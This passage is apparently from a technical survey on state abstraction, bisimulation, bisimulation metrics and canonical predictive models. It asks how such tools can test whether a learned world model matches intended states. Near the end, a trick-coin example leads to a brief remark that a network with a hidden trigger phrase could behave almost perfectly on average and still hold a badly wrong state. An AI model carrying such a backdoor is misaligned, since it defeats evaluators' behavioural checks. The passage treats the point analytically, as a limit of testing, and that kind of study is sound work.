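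Exact refinement can be expensive. Ferns and colleagues give a bound that grows with the number of actions times the cube of the number of states. For the 21 million states of the taxi experiment and eight compass directions, that comes to about 7 × 10²² operations. Dean and Givan designed their version to work on compact descriptions of a world, without listing its states, but they also prove that finding the coarsest partition in such a description is NP-hard in general. The definition is also unforgiving, since a difference of one in a million between two probabilities is enough to keep two states apart. (Bisimulation metrics, which measure how far apart two states are, address this.)

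### A sensible concept that is not a bisimulation

The concept "at an end" divides the line into {1,5} and {2,3,4}. It is a sensible concept, but the two blocks do not form a bisimulation. A step left reaches an end from position 2 but not from position 3, so someone who knows only that the walker is not at an end cannot work out whether its next step will reach one. The two ends also differ, because a step left is legal from 5 but not from 1.

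Suppose that stepping off the line now leaves the walker where it is, so the legality of moves no longer distinguishes positions. If the algorithm starts by separating the ends, {1,5}, from the other positions, {2,3,4}, it again separates all five positions after one round. A model therefore has to keep track of the walker's exact position to predict correctly, for every sequence of moves, when the walker will be at an end.

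Most everyday concepts are probably like this one. "The diamond is in the vault" does not specify whether a thief knows the combination, which affects whether the diamond will be there tomorrow. A good predictive model would therefore split the concept into many states. It would then fail a test that requires its partition to be identical to the two-block partition people have in mind, but that failure would not count against it. A fairer test is whether the concept is a union of the model's blocks.

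Some coarse concepts do form a bisimulation. On a ring of six positions with no reward, "even" and "odd" form one, because every step left or right switches between them. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) describes an agent that has to reach the exit at the far end of a wide hallway. Its sideways position doesn't affect its progress, so the agent can treat each row of the floor as one state.

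### What a reward-trained agent can forget

A bisimulation preserves every reward and every probability of moving between blocks, but an agent can do well with an abstraction that preserves much less. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders five kinds of state abstraction from strictest to loosest. The definitions use *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions, and *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action and then following a given policy, with later rewards counting for less.

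| What the abstraction preserves | States may merge if they have the same | What an agent can forget |
|---|---|---|
| The model | rewards and chances of reaching each block (bisimulation) | details that never affect reward |
| Values under all policies | Q-value for every action under every policy | whether a payoff is certain or a gamble |
| Optimal values | Q-value for every action under the best policy | later dangers that the best policy avoids |
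| Best action and its value | best action, with the same value | how bad the other actions are |
| Best action | best action | how far away the reward is |

Abel reports that any abstraction that meets the condition in one row also meets the conditions in all the rows below it. Small examples show what is lost at each step down the table.

Suppose one state leads to a certain reward of 5, another leads to a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, and no later choice affects either reward. Both states have the same expected value under every policy, so an abstraction that preserves only those values may merge them. A bisimulation must keep them separate because they lead to different rewards. An agent using the merged state would get the same average reward, but it could not report which option was risky.

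Suppose two corridors each have two rooms before an exit that gives a reward of 10. Every room has a lever, but only the lever in the second room of corridor A has an effect, which is a reward of −100. The best policy is to walk straight through both corridors. The two first rooms have the same optimal Q-values, so an abstraction that preserves optimal values may merge them, even though a policy that pulled levers would get very different returns from each. It has to keep the second rooms apart, because pulling the lever is far worse in one than in the other. The next abstraction in the table may merge those too, since walking on is the best action in both and has the same value. An agent with these states still collects every available reward, but none of its states distinguishes the room with the dangerous lever.

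On the line, only the last abstraction merges any positions. Suppose reaching position 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the walk, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. Positions 1 to 4 then have values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the first four rows keep them separate. But the best action is "right" in all four, so the last abstraction merges them. An agent that uses this abstraction and always steps right gets a perfect score on the task, because it reaches the reward as quickly as one that knows its position. However, it wrongly merges six of the ten pairs of positions, so its Rand index against the intended partition is 0.4.

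Walsh, Li and Littman give a slightly richer example in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. An agent moves through a small grid, and its state consists of X and Y coordinates, a colour and a counter. The agent can advance the counter for a fixed penalty, or the colour for a penalty that depends on the current colour. They worked out which of the four variables each of the three loosest abstractions needs.

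- To preserve optimal values, the agent needs colour, Y and X.
- To preserve the best action and its value, it needs Y and X.
- To preserve only the best action, it needs X.

States that differ only in the counter can be merged from the start because the counter has no effect. The colour affects only the penalty for an action that is never worth taking, so states that differ only in colour can be merged once the abstraction no longer has to preserve the values of suboptimal actions.

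#### Learning with merged states

With the loosest abstraction, an agent can follow the best policy using only the blocks, but it may not be able to find that policy from the blocks alone. A planner that works with merged states uses rewards and transitions averaged over each block, and the averages can make a worse action look better. In the grid example, planning with X alone gives a suboptimal policy. Walsh and colleagues report that planning with any of the other four abstractions gives an optimal one.

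They report similar results for Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q-values from experience. It converges to an optimal policy with the three strictest abstractions. If the states preserve only the best action and its value, the estimates may never converge unless the agent's behaviour stays fixed, though the actions with the highest estimates are still optimal. If the states preserve only the best action, Q-learning can converge to a poor policy.

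These results limit what an agent can safely forget while it is still learning. They apply less to a trained network, which may have kept distinctions during training and lost them later, or learned a policy directly without estimating values. Perfect performance from every state shows only that the agent does not merge states that have no best action in common, so it is weak evidence that the agent has the intended partition.

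An agent that has to perform several tasks may need to distinguish more states than it would for one task. Suppose the walker has to go to position 2 and stay there in one task, and do the same at position 4 in another. In the first task the best actions at positions 1 to 5 are right, stay, left, left, left. In the second they are right, right, right, stay, left. No two positions have the same pair of best actions, so an agent that performs both tasks perfectly with one set of states needs all five positions, even if it remembers only what to do. Walsh and colleagues use a similarly cautious method for carrying an abstraction over to new tasks, which keeps a variable if any of the earlier tasks needed it. But adding tasks helps only if the distinction matters in them. For example, an agent would not learn which levers are dangerous from a hundred tasks in which it should never pull a lever.

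### Mirror images and renamed actions

Suppose now that the reward is at position 3. Bisimulation keeps positions 2 and 4 separate because a step right reaches the reward from 2 but leads away from it at 4. Yet the problem is the same from both positions, with left and right swapped. *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ravindran and Barto, 2001) extended Dean and Givan's method to such cases with *MDP homomorphisms*, which rename actions as well as merge states.

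A homomorphism maps each state s to a state f(s) of a smaller MDP, and each action a available in s to an action gₛ(a) there. The action mapping depends on s, so the same action can have different new names in different states. After the renaming, rewards and probabilities have to match exactly as they do in a bisimulation. On the line, "left" and "right" become "towards the centre" and "away from the centre", and the blocks are {3}, {2,4} and {1,5}. If "right" fails one time in ten and "left" never does, the line is no longer symmetric and this mapping is not a homomorphism.

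Ravindran and Barto's example is a square grid with a goal in one corner, where moving east on one side of the diagonal is equivalent to moving north on the other. Dean and Givan's method cannot reduce this grid, but a homomorphism merges each square with its mirror image across the diagonal, which would reduce a 10 × 10 grid from 100 states to 55. Ravindran and Barto prove that optimal Q-values are the same in the reduced grid, and that any optimal policy for it can be converted into an optimal policy for the original.

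The translation back needs information that the folded state lacks, because an agent that has decided to move towards the centre must still know which side it is on to choose between left and right. So a network could plan with merged positions and store the side elsewhere for its final output. Someone who examined only the planning part would find a wrong merge, even though the network as a whole still distinguishes the two sides. Whether the merge is wrong also depends on what people intend. If they care only about the distance to the reward, {2,4} is a good state.

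### How the training target shapes the partition

In all of these examples, changing the reward changes the coarsest bisimulation. The same dependence appears in networks trained to represent a world. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies it in a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In a JEPA, an encoder turns each image into a vector, called its encoding, and a second network predicts the next image's encoding from the current one and the action. Yu and colleagues add a third network, trained to estimate a chosen quantity, such as the reward, from the encoding.

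Let E be the encoder, T the network that predicts the next encoding, K the added network and p the chosen quantity. If action a turns image o into image f(o, a), perfect training means that

T(E(o), a) = E(f(o, a))  and  K(E(o)) = p(o)

for every image and action. Yu and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic world, a perfectly trained encoder gives different encodings to any two images that the coarsest bisimulation separates, with p in place of the reward.

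To prove this, first suppose that p differs between two images. Their encodings must differ too, because K computes p from the encoding alone. Next, suppose that p is the same now but would differ after some sequence of actions. If the two encodings were equal, T would predict equal encodings after each action, so K could not give the two different values of p at the end. The encodings must therefore have differed from the start.

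#### Counting objects

Yu and colleagues tested this on small images containing zero to eight objects. The two actions are adding an object and removing one. All objects in an episode have the same shape and colour, and they move to new random places after every action. The reward is 1 when there are exactly four objects and 0 otherwise.

The coarsest bisimulation groups the encodings into nine blocks, one for each count, although the reward has only two values. For bisimulation, this world is a line of nine positions with the reward in the middle. Adding one object leads to the reward from three objects but not from five, so the first round of refinement separates 3 and 5 from each other and from the rest. The second round separates 2 and 6, the third 1 and 7, and the fourth 0 and 8.

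The researchers compared four ways of training the encoder. To see what information it kept, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the images from the encodings, without letting the decoder's training change the encoder.

| Training signal for the encoder | Distinctions that perfect training requires | Resulting encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics and reward | All nine counts | Nine clusters, with shape, colour and position lost |
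| Dynamics and a random function of the image | Almost every pair of images | No grouping by count, with position and some shape and colour kept |
| Reward alone | Four objects against any other number | Three rough groups: 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 |
| Dynamics alone | None | One cluster |

The result in the last row follows from the equations. If an encoder gives every image the same vector, the next vector is trivial to predict, so without a second target nothing prevents complete collapse. The first row is more encouraging. The network's label meant only "four or not four", but together with the dynamics it was enough to make the network separate images by number, as a person would. With a random target and the same images and actions, the encodings did not group by number at all.

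However, the theorem is one-sided, like the one Teoh and colleagues proved. It rules out wrong merges (relative to the bisimulation for p) but not wrong splits. Yu and colleagues saw some splitting in practice, as compact clusters sometimes spread into large blobs during training. Their plots show the moments when the clusters were most compact, so the nine neat clusters are a best case. The theorem does not explain why the images within each cluster came together.

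The design of the world may partly explain this. The objects jump to random places after every action, so no network can predict where they will be, and encoding their positions would increase the prediction error. Training therefore favours dropping position. It does not similarly favour dropping shape and colour, which stay fixed through an episode and are easy to predict. Yu and colleagues also chose a very deep encoder (69 layers) to encourage merging, and a shallower one might have kept more information.

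The theorem also assumes zero error. With a small error, two images could have different encodings that are too close together for anything downstream to use the difference. A version for finite data protects only pairs of images that the data show to be different, either because p differs or because the same actions lead to a difference later. More data can add protected pairs but never remove any.

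For someone with an intended partition in mind, the choice of p matters more than any of these details. If people care about colour but neither the target nor its future values depend on it, a perfectly trained encoder may discard colour. An engineer who wants the encoder to keep a distinction has to choose a target that depends on it, now or after some sequence of actions.

### When merging does not lead to the smallest model

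So far we have taken the world's states as given and asked which of them to merge. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, start instead from what an agent can observe. They want to test AI agents in simulated worlds before deployment, and they ask how small such a simulation can be without the agent being able to tell the difference. All that matters to the agent is the *interface*, which gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions. Many different world models can produce the same interface.

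Rosas and colleagues define a reduction as a way of merging a model's states that leaves the interface unchanged and still lets the merged state determine the probabilities of what comes next. They prove that the reductions of a model are exactly its bisimulations. Any simulation can therefore be simplified by merging all its bisimilar states without any agent noticing, but this usually doesn't produce the smallest possible model.

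The result of merging states can depend on the starting model, even among models that produce the same observations. Suppose a machine tosses a coin out of sight under a cup, lifts the cup to show the result, and starts again. A natural model has three states: ready, covered heads and covered tails. None of them can merge, because each leads to a different next observation. Now suppose a second machine tosses the coin only as the cup goes up. Its model needs only two states, ready and covered, which cannot merge either. Both machines alternate between showing a covered cup and showing a fair result, so no observer could tell them apart. Yet merging states cannot turn either model into the other.

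The two "ready" states have the same observable future, but they are not bisimilar, because the states that follow them differ. Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009), in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use "trace equivalence" for the weaker relation of having the same observable future, and show that its relationship to bisimulation depends on how much of the state an observer can see. In tests of a model, bisimulation can therefore separate two states that no outside experiment could distinguish.

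### The canonical predictive model

The problem does not arise for models whose states contain only information available from past observations. The three-state coin model is not such a model, since "covered heads" contains information about the next observation that is unavailable from earlier ones. Rosas and colleagues call a model *predictive* if its state contains no such information. An observer of the first machine can know only that it is ready, or that the coin is covered and equally likely to be heads or tails. These two states of knowledge form a predictive model identical to the two-state model of the second machine.

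Rosas and colleagues prove that this always happens. If we take any predictive model of an interface and merge all its bisimilar states, we get the same model each time, apart from the names of the states. This is the *canonical predictive model*, also called the ε-transducer, and it is the smallest predictive model there is. Its states are groups of histories. Two histories h and h′ belong together if

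p(outcomes | h, actions) = p(outcomes | h′, actions)

for every sequence of future actions and every sequence of outcomes that may follow. This is the Myhill–Nerode rule with "how likely" in place of "valid".

By the theorem, any system that predicts an interface perfectly from its history must keep every distinction in the canonical model, so any human concept that is a union of canonical states is also a union of the system's states. The guarantee is again one-sided, because the system may still make any number of wrong splits. Experiments on a trained network are needed to determine whether its activations contain these states.

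The theorem does not guarantee this for concepts finer than the canonical states. For example, most people would say the covered coin already lies heads up or tails up, but the canonical model has no separate states for the two, because nothing in the past reveals which it is.

Rosas and colleagues give a larger example, in which a robot handles a deck of 13 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. The deck has 13! ≈ 6.2 billion possible orders, but the researchers say that the robot needs only the number of red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle, which takes about 13² states. That is enough until the first card returns to the top. After that, the order of the colours matters as well, but fewer than 2¹⁴ = 16,384 states still suffice. In either case, the canonical model has no state for "the ace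 is on top". A card player looking for that concept in a perfect predictor of colours could not count on finding it, and more training on colours would not help.

An evaluator may also want to run a model backwards to see how an agent arrived at a bad outcome. Rosas and colleagues show that this works only if the current state and the last action determine the probability of each previous state, whatever other actions the agent takes. In their example, shuffling breaks this condition, but the model of the deck would be reversible if the robot could instead move the bottom card back to the top. A model that is ideal for prediction may therefore be useless for tracing causes.

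### Compact or readable

Canonical models are the smallest only among predictive models. To reduce the number of states further, Rosas and colleagues allow the "probabilities" of a model's states to be negative, as long as they add up to 1 and every prediction about outcomes is still an ordinary probability. These models can always be reduced to a minimal number of states, and practical algorithms can do this.

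Bisimulation merges only states that have identical futures. The generalised models can also remove a state whose future is a weighted sum of the futures of other states. Suppose a box has two bulbs, an operator can set which of them work, and testing either bulb burns out both. An ordinary model needs four states: neither bulb works, only the left works, only the right works, and both work. But the predictions for "both" equal those for "only left" plus those for "only right" minus those for "neither". The probability that the left bulb lights when tested is then 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and for the right bulb it is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Three states are therefore enough if a state can have a weight of −1.

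However, nobody can run the smaller model as a simulation in the usual way, by drawing its next state at random, because no event has a probability of −1. Rosas and colleagues therefore call such models opaque, and see a fundamental trade-off between efficiency and interpretability.

A model can be opaque without having merged anything wrongly. The four settings of the box still have four different sets of weights, and a simple rule could recover each setting from them. But the compact model has no separate state for "both bulbs work". An inspector who expected one state per human concept would conclude that the model failed to represent this one, even though all its predictions about the bulbs are correct.

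## Approximate equivalence and how much error it allows

The Myhill–Nerode test, bisimulation and the canonical predictive model all require exact agreement, which is rare in trained networks. A network might give "left" a probability of 0.3312 after "right, right" and 0.3309 after the equivalent history "right, stay, right". An exact test would put these two histories in different states, and it would separate almost all other pairs for the same reason.

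Vafa and colleagues' threshold of 0.01 avoids this by turning each probability into a yes or a no, but it discards every other difference between probabilities, including large ones. An alternative is to measure how far apart two states are and then decide how much distance to tolerate.

Exact matching fails on much simpler systems too. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016) generated a random MDP with 100 states and three actions, in which each action leads to one of two random states with equal probability. No two states had the same optimal Q-values, so exact merging left all 100 states separate.

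### A distance that refers to itself

Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a *bisimulation metric*, a distance between states that is zero exactly when they are bisimilar and otherwise says how different their futures are. In a convenient scaling, it is

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ · T(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ].

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. In the second, P(s, a) is the distribution over next states, T measures how far apart two such distributions are, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Taking the maximum over actions means that the distance between two states is determined by the action that distinguishes them most.

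T is a *transport distance*, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn the first distribution into the second. Moving probability from one state to another contributes the amount moved times the distance d between the two states, and T is the smallest possible total. Suppose "right" leads to position 4 with probability 0.90 from one state and 0.89 from another, and otherwise to position 3. The smallest total comes from moving 0.01 of the probability from 4 to 3, so T is 0.01 × d(3, 4). If positions 3 and 4 have similar futures, T is close to zero, whereas an exact bisimulation would separate the two states if 3 and 4 differ at all.

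The formula defines the distances in terms of themselves, because T depends on them. The solution is a fixed point, a set of distances that the formula leaves unchanged. To find it, we start with all distances at zero and apply the formula repeatedly. The first round accounts for differences in immediate reward, the second adds differences one step later, and so on, much as each round of the refinement algorithm covers one more step. The distances never shrink from one round to the next, and they converge.

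Take two states that the agent can never leave, one paying 1.0 per step and the other 0.9, with a discount of 0.9. The only transport plan moves all the probability from one state to the other, so the distance must satisfy d = 0.1 + 0.9 d, which gives d = 1. The rounds approach this as 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on. The states' values, meaning the total discounted rewards, are 10 and 9, so the distance equals the gap in value. (Ferns and colleagues usually multiply rewards by 1 − γ, which keeps all distances between 0 and 1 and would make this one 0.1.)

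For any two states, Ferns and colleagues prove that

|V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′),

where V* is the value under the best policy. The proof is an induction over the rounds. If the bound holds after one round, then moving probability between states changes the expected value by at most the transport cost, so the bound also holds after the next.

Two states can have the same value and still be far apart. In the earlier example, one state always leads to a reward of 5, and the other leads to 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both have the same value, but matching their outcomes means moving all the probability a distance of 5, so with a discount of 0.9 the states are 4.5 apart.

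### What the distance costs to compute

Each round must solve a transport problem for every action and every pair of states. Ferns and colleagues' bound on the number of operations grows with the fourth power of the number of states. The taxi experiment has 21 million states and eight directions. At a discount of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, the bound is roughly 10³³ operations, compared with 7 × 10²² for exact refinement.

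They also describe a version that counts any two non-bisimilar states as equally far apart when it compares distributions. It was 100 to 10,000 times faster in their experiments, but it brings back some of the fragility. On a 5 × 5 grid with a discount of 0.9, raising the tolerance made this version jump almost directly from merging nothing to merging everything, while the full metric merged states more gradually.

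Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, found a better method for systems without actions, such as an MDP under a fixed policy. They pair the runs of two such systems by sharing randomness between them, while each system still follows its own probabilities. For example, if the success rates are 0.90 and 0.89, one random number can decide both outcomes so that they differ only one time in a hundred. The distance is the smallest expected total of discounted reward differences over all pairings in which neither system's next step depends on the other's future.

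Researchers in probability theory already used this kind of distance between random processes. Calo and colleagues noticed that it has the same equation as the bisimulation metric, and that the whole problem can be written as a single linear program. Their algorithm, Sinkhorn Value Iteration, solves a smoothed version of the transport problems while it updates the distances, instead of solving each one exactly in every round. They report that it is significantly more efficient than the best earlier methods. But it still has to process pairs of states, and the taxi world has about 4 × 10¹⁴ pairs.

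Their formulation also suits the question of matching because it can compare two systems with entirely different states. One system can be the street map and the other a network's model of it, as long as their states have comparable rewards or labels. The formulation then measures the distance between a place in the world and a state in the model.

### From distances back to states

To determine which situations the model treats as the same from the distances between its states, someone has to choose a tolerance and merge the states that lie within it.

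#### Closeness does not chain

With a third inescapable state, the example has states A, B and C, with rewards of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90 per step. The distance is 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 1 between A and C. With a tolerance of 0.5, A may merge with B, and B with C, but not A with C. The groupings {A, B}, {C} and {A}, {B, C} are both within the tolerance, and the metric gives no reason to prefer either. Merging every chain of close states would group all three, and a long enough chain would also group states with rewards of 1 and 0.

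Approximate equivalence, unlike exact equivalence, is not transitive. States A and C can each be within the tolerance of B but twice the tolerance apart, so approximate methods need a rule for grouping them. Ferns and colleagues pick a few "seed" states and group each with the states within the tolerance around it. If B is the seed, all three states land in one block. Abel and colleagues merge states greedily in the order they come up, and they shuffled that order between trials because it affects the result. A count of wrong merges based on such a partition therefore partly reflects the choice of seeds or the order.

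Closeness within ε is transitive if every distance between states is either at most ε or more than 2ε. Two states that are both within ε of a third can be at most 2ε apart, and since no distance lies between ε and 2ε, they must be within ε of each other. A histogram of distances with a clear gap between ε and 2ε would therefore support treating the partition as unique. Without that gap, it is safer to report the distances themselves, or to repeat the merging with many seeds and report how much the blocks change.

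#### Late differences almost vanish

Suppose two states lead to the same rewards, except that one pays 1 more after 50 steps. With a discount of 0.9, this difference adds only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 to the distance between them, so a tolerance of 0.01 would merge the two states. If the reward represents a diamond still being in its vault, the metric barely distinguishes a state with a thief who needs 50 steps to open the door from one with no thief.

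A discount of 0.99 raises the same difference to 0.61. But a discount closer to 1 also makes small errors add up over a longer future.

#### Guarantees that run out

Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2020), in *Environment Shaping in Reinforcement Learning using State Abstraction*, quote a bound from lecture notes by Nan Jiang. Let the rewards of merged states differ by at most ε_R, and let their probabilities of reaching the various blocks differ by at most ε_T in total. The error in the optimal Q-values is then at most

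ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T R_max / (2(1 − γ)²),

where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step. With a discount of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1, exact rewards and a transition error of 0.01, this comes to 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0002 = 49.5. The highest possible value in such a world is 100, so a transition error of one in a hundred permits an error of about half the scale.

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because misplaced probability may land on a state whose value is lower by up to 100, and the other because the same error can recur at every step. The bound is pessimistic but not absurd. Suppose two merged states both give a reward of 1 per step. The agent can stay in the first forever, but in the second it has a 0.005 probability per step of falling into a pit with no reward. The states' transition probabilities differ by 0.01 in total, yet their values are 100 and about 67. Any single value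 assigned to the merged state will be off by at least 16 for one of the two original states.

The guarantee is even weaker for an agent that acts on these estimates. A second bound in the same lemma limits the reward it loses by doing so to 2/(1 − γ) times the error in the Q-values. Here that limit is 9,900, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100.

Abel and colleagues prove similar bounds for four ways of merging states. If merged states have Q-values within ε of each other, the loss from planning with them is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². If instead their rewards and transition probabilities are within ε, the bound is 2ε(1 + γ(n − 1))/(1 − γ)³ for n states. The other two methods compare the relative sizes of Q-values. The table uses an error of 0.01 throughout.

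| What the bound limits | Discount 0.9, highest value 10 | Discount 0.99, highest value 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in Q-values, from transition errors (Kamalaruban and colleagues) | 0.45 | 49.5 |
| Reward lost by acting on those Q-values (Kamalaruban and colleagues) | 9 | 9,900 |
| Reward lost by merging similar Q-values (Abel and colleagues) | 2 | 200 |
| Reward lost by merging similar rewards and transitions, 100 states (Abel and colleagues) | 1,802 | 1,980,200 |

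The last row is so much larger partly because Abel and colleagues apply their tolerance to each block separately. A hundred small differences in transition probability can then add up, whereas the bound in the first row limits their total.

In practice the losses can be far smaller. Abel and colleagues tested merging by Q-values in several small worlds with a discount of 0.95. In one, a taxi task with 626 states, the agent picks up passengers and drops them off. Merging with tolerances between 0.02 and 0.025 removed some states, and the agent lost no value. At 0.025 the bound equals 20, the highest possible value, so it gave no guarantee even though the agent lost nothing. Above 0.025, performance fell sharply, because an agent that loses one essential distinction may never reach the goal. In the random 100-state world, which offers many nearly optimal policies, the loss grew smoothly.

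An evaluator therefore learns little from the worst-case bounds at the discounts researchers commonly use, and must measure the loss directly. Even a measured loss of zero shows only that the agent gives up no reward. For example, the agent that always steps right on the five-position line loses no reward, although it merges six of the ten pairs of positions.

### Training a network to respect the distance

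Nobody can compute a bisimulation metric over all possible camera images, so reinforcement learning researchers have trained encoders to make the distance between two images' encodings match an estimate of how much the agent's future would differ between them. If this worked well, the encoder would give two images of the same situation nearly the same encoding, whatever the background.

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, compared five such methods on 34 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk or balance a pole. The agent received numerical measurements in 20 of the tasks and images in the other 14. The researchers added distractions such as random numbers, background photographs or videos, and static, which produced 370 combinations of task and distraction. They also tested two baselines that learn no metric. Soft actor-critic (SAC)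 is a standard learning algorithm. DeepMDP also trains its encoder to predict rewards and its own next encoding, much like the networks that Yu and colleagues trained to count objects.

Earlier studies had mostly reported the reward that agents earned, which leaves open whether the metric was responsible. Luo and colleagues therefore also measured what the encoders ignored. Let Pos be the average distance between the encodings of two observations that show the same underlying state with different distractions, and Neg the average distance between those of two randomly chosen observations. The *denoising factor* is

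(Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

The factor is 1 if distractions don't affect the encoding, and 0 if they move it as much as a change to a random observation would. For example, if Pos is 1 and Neg is 3, the factor is 0.5.

The factor detects wrong splits caused by distractions, but it can miss wrong merges completely. An encoder that ignored the background and also merged positions 2, 3 and 4 of the line would have a Pos of zero and a Neg above zero, so it would get a perfect score of 1.

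Among the metric methods, SimSR did best on most tasks with numerical measurements and RAP on most tasks with images, while DBC, which earlier papers often used for comparison, consistently came last. The two baselines did surprisingly well. Luo and colleagues then looked more closely at six of the tasks with numerical measurements and added layer normalisation, a routine step that rescales the numbers inside a network. The table shows their results averaged over the six tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000.

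| Method | Learns a metric? | Average return | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | 776 | 772 |

Normalisation more than doubled DeepMDP's return and brought it level with SimSR, which already included a normalisation step. SimSR also trains its network to predict the next encoding, and removing that part badly hurt its performance.

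To isolate the metric's contribution, Luo and colleagues trained separate encoders only on the metric objective, using data collected by a SAC agent. These encoders filtered out some distractions, but less than encoders trained only to predict their own next encoding did. Adding the metric objective to that prediction task generally did not improve the denoising factor. Most of the benefit that earlier papers credited to metrics seems to have come from prediction and normalisation.

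This reflects the approximations more than the bisimulation metric itself. Luo and colleagues prove that the exact metric would ignore distractions perfectly in worlds like these. But the trainable versions compare states only under the agent's current policy, rather than under the action that best distinguishes them, and they estimate rewards from old data from other policies. MICo can also assign a state a nonzero distance from itself. A small distance in one of these encoders is therefore weak evidence that two situations are bisimilar.

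The choice of test also mattered. Much of the earlier evidence came from tasks with greyscale videos in the background, which Luo and colleagues found were not much harder than tasks with no distraction. Plain static was the hardest background. All the tasks involve controlling simulated bodies, mostly to move around, and the results may differ on other kinds of tasks.

### Running one system inside the other

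When the true states are known, an approximate match can be scored more directly, as Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026) do in *ATLAS* to check whether their system has recovered the workings of a simulated agent. ATLAS runs experiments on the agent, fits small recurrent networks to its behaviour, and then selects a next experiment for which the fitted networks predict different outcomes. The two simulated agents repeatedly chose between two options, each of which might or might not give a reward. One agent used Q-learning, so its state consists of two numbers, its current value estimates for the two options. The other used a different learning rule, the leaky actor-critic.

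The score requires two translators, small networks that Éltető and colleagues trained on recorded states. One converts the agent's state into a state of the fitted model, and the other does the reverse. The test then goes as follows.

1. Take a state of the agent and translate it into a state of the model.
2. Run the model for 32 steps on the same choices and rewards that the agent had.
3. Translate the model's states back and measure how far they are from the agent's real ones.
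4. Repeat all this with the roles reversed, and average the two errors.

The two directions detect different mistakes. If the model has merged two of the agent's states, simulating the agent inside the model fails, because nothing can translate the merged state back correctly. If the model makes distinctions that the agent lacks, this direction can still succeed, because any of the model's versions of a state will do, but errors appear when the agent has to simulate the model. A lookup table of histories, for example, would do well at simulating the agent but badly when the agent has to simulate it. The two errors are therefore worth reading separately, and Éltető and colleagues plot them separately as well as averaging them.

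For the Q-learning agent, models fitted to 100 ATLAS experiments scored as well as models fitted to 500 random ones. For both agents, the error after 100 experiments was significantly lower with ATLAS than with random experiments. In a stricter check on structure, 100 ATLAS experiments were enough for all eight runs to recover the correct diagram of which variables influence which, for both agents, while random experiments took 1,000 to do so.

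The score has three weaknesses. Each translator has eight hidden layers, so it could find a correspondence too complicated for Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who want a simple one, to accept as a shared world model. The score also averages over time and over typical states, which can hide a large error in a rare state. Finally, Éltető and colleagues divide the squared error by the standard deviation of the states, where the variance would be the natural choice. By this formula, doubling all the numbers in a model's state doubles the error of translating into that state, although they call the score scale-invariant. Comparisons between models whose states have different scales therefore need some caution.

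### When similar behaviour implies similar states

ATLAS starts from known states, but more often an evaluator knows only that a network's predictions are close to correct and wants to infer that its states are close to the right ones. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies when this inference is valid. A transducer is a model with hidden states that takes in actions and produces outputs, like the world models of Rosas and colleagues.

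Cifuentes calls one model an approximate reduction of another, with error ε, if a map from the larger model's states to the smaller one's nearly preserves each step. For every state and action, the probability of any event involving the output and the next mapped state may differ between the models by at most ε. The same limit applies to the starting probabilities. Unlike membership in a block, these reductions can be chained with a bound on the total error. For example, a reduction with error 0.01 followed by one with error 0.02 gives a reduction with error of at most 0.03.

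Similar states can eventually behave differently. Suppose one machine always prints 0, while another has a 0.001 probability of printing 1 at each step. The second machine has a 5% chance of printing a 1 within 50 steps and a 99% chance within 5,000. If later behaviour is discounted by a factor of γ per step, Cifuentes proves that the difference in behaviour stays below ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the difference per step. With γ = 0.9, the bound in this example is 0.1 on a scale that goes up to 10, but there is no such guarantee without discounting.

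#### Ordinary models

Without further restrictions on the models, the inference from behaviour to states fails completely. For example, no observer could tell apart the two coin machines of the previous section, but their states don't match. The best map from the three-state machine to the two-state one sends both "covered heads" and "covered tails" to "covered". The next result is always heads from "covered heads" but heads only half the time from "covered", so the map has an error of 1/2.

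Cifuentes proves the stronger result that, for some quite simple behaviours, no model that produces them is an approximate reduction of all the others with an error below 1, the largest possible error. Even when nearby behaviours are also allowed, there is still no common model with an error below 1/2.

#### Predictive models and rare histories

Each behaviour has exactly one canonical predictive model, so considering only these models solves the problem when behaviour is identical. But Cifuentes shows that a tiny change in behaviour can change the canonical model a lot.

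For example, a trick coin might be fair unless its first 20 tosses all come up heads, after which it always shows heads. The chance of that run is about one in a million, so no test of behaviour can separate the trick coin from a fair one with more than about that probability. The fair coin's canonical model has one state, while the trick coin's has 22, because its states must track the length of the initial run of heads and how the run ended. In one of these states the coin always shows heads, so any map onto the fair coin's model has an error of at least 1/2. A network with a hidden trigger phrase would similarly have nearly perfect average behaviour but one badly wrong state.

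#### Linear models

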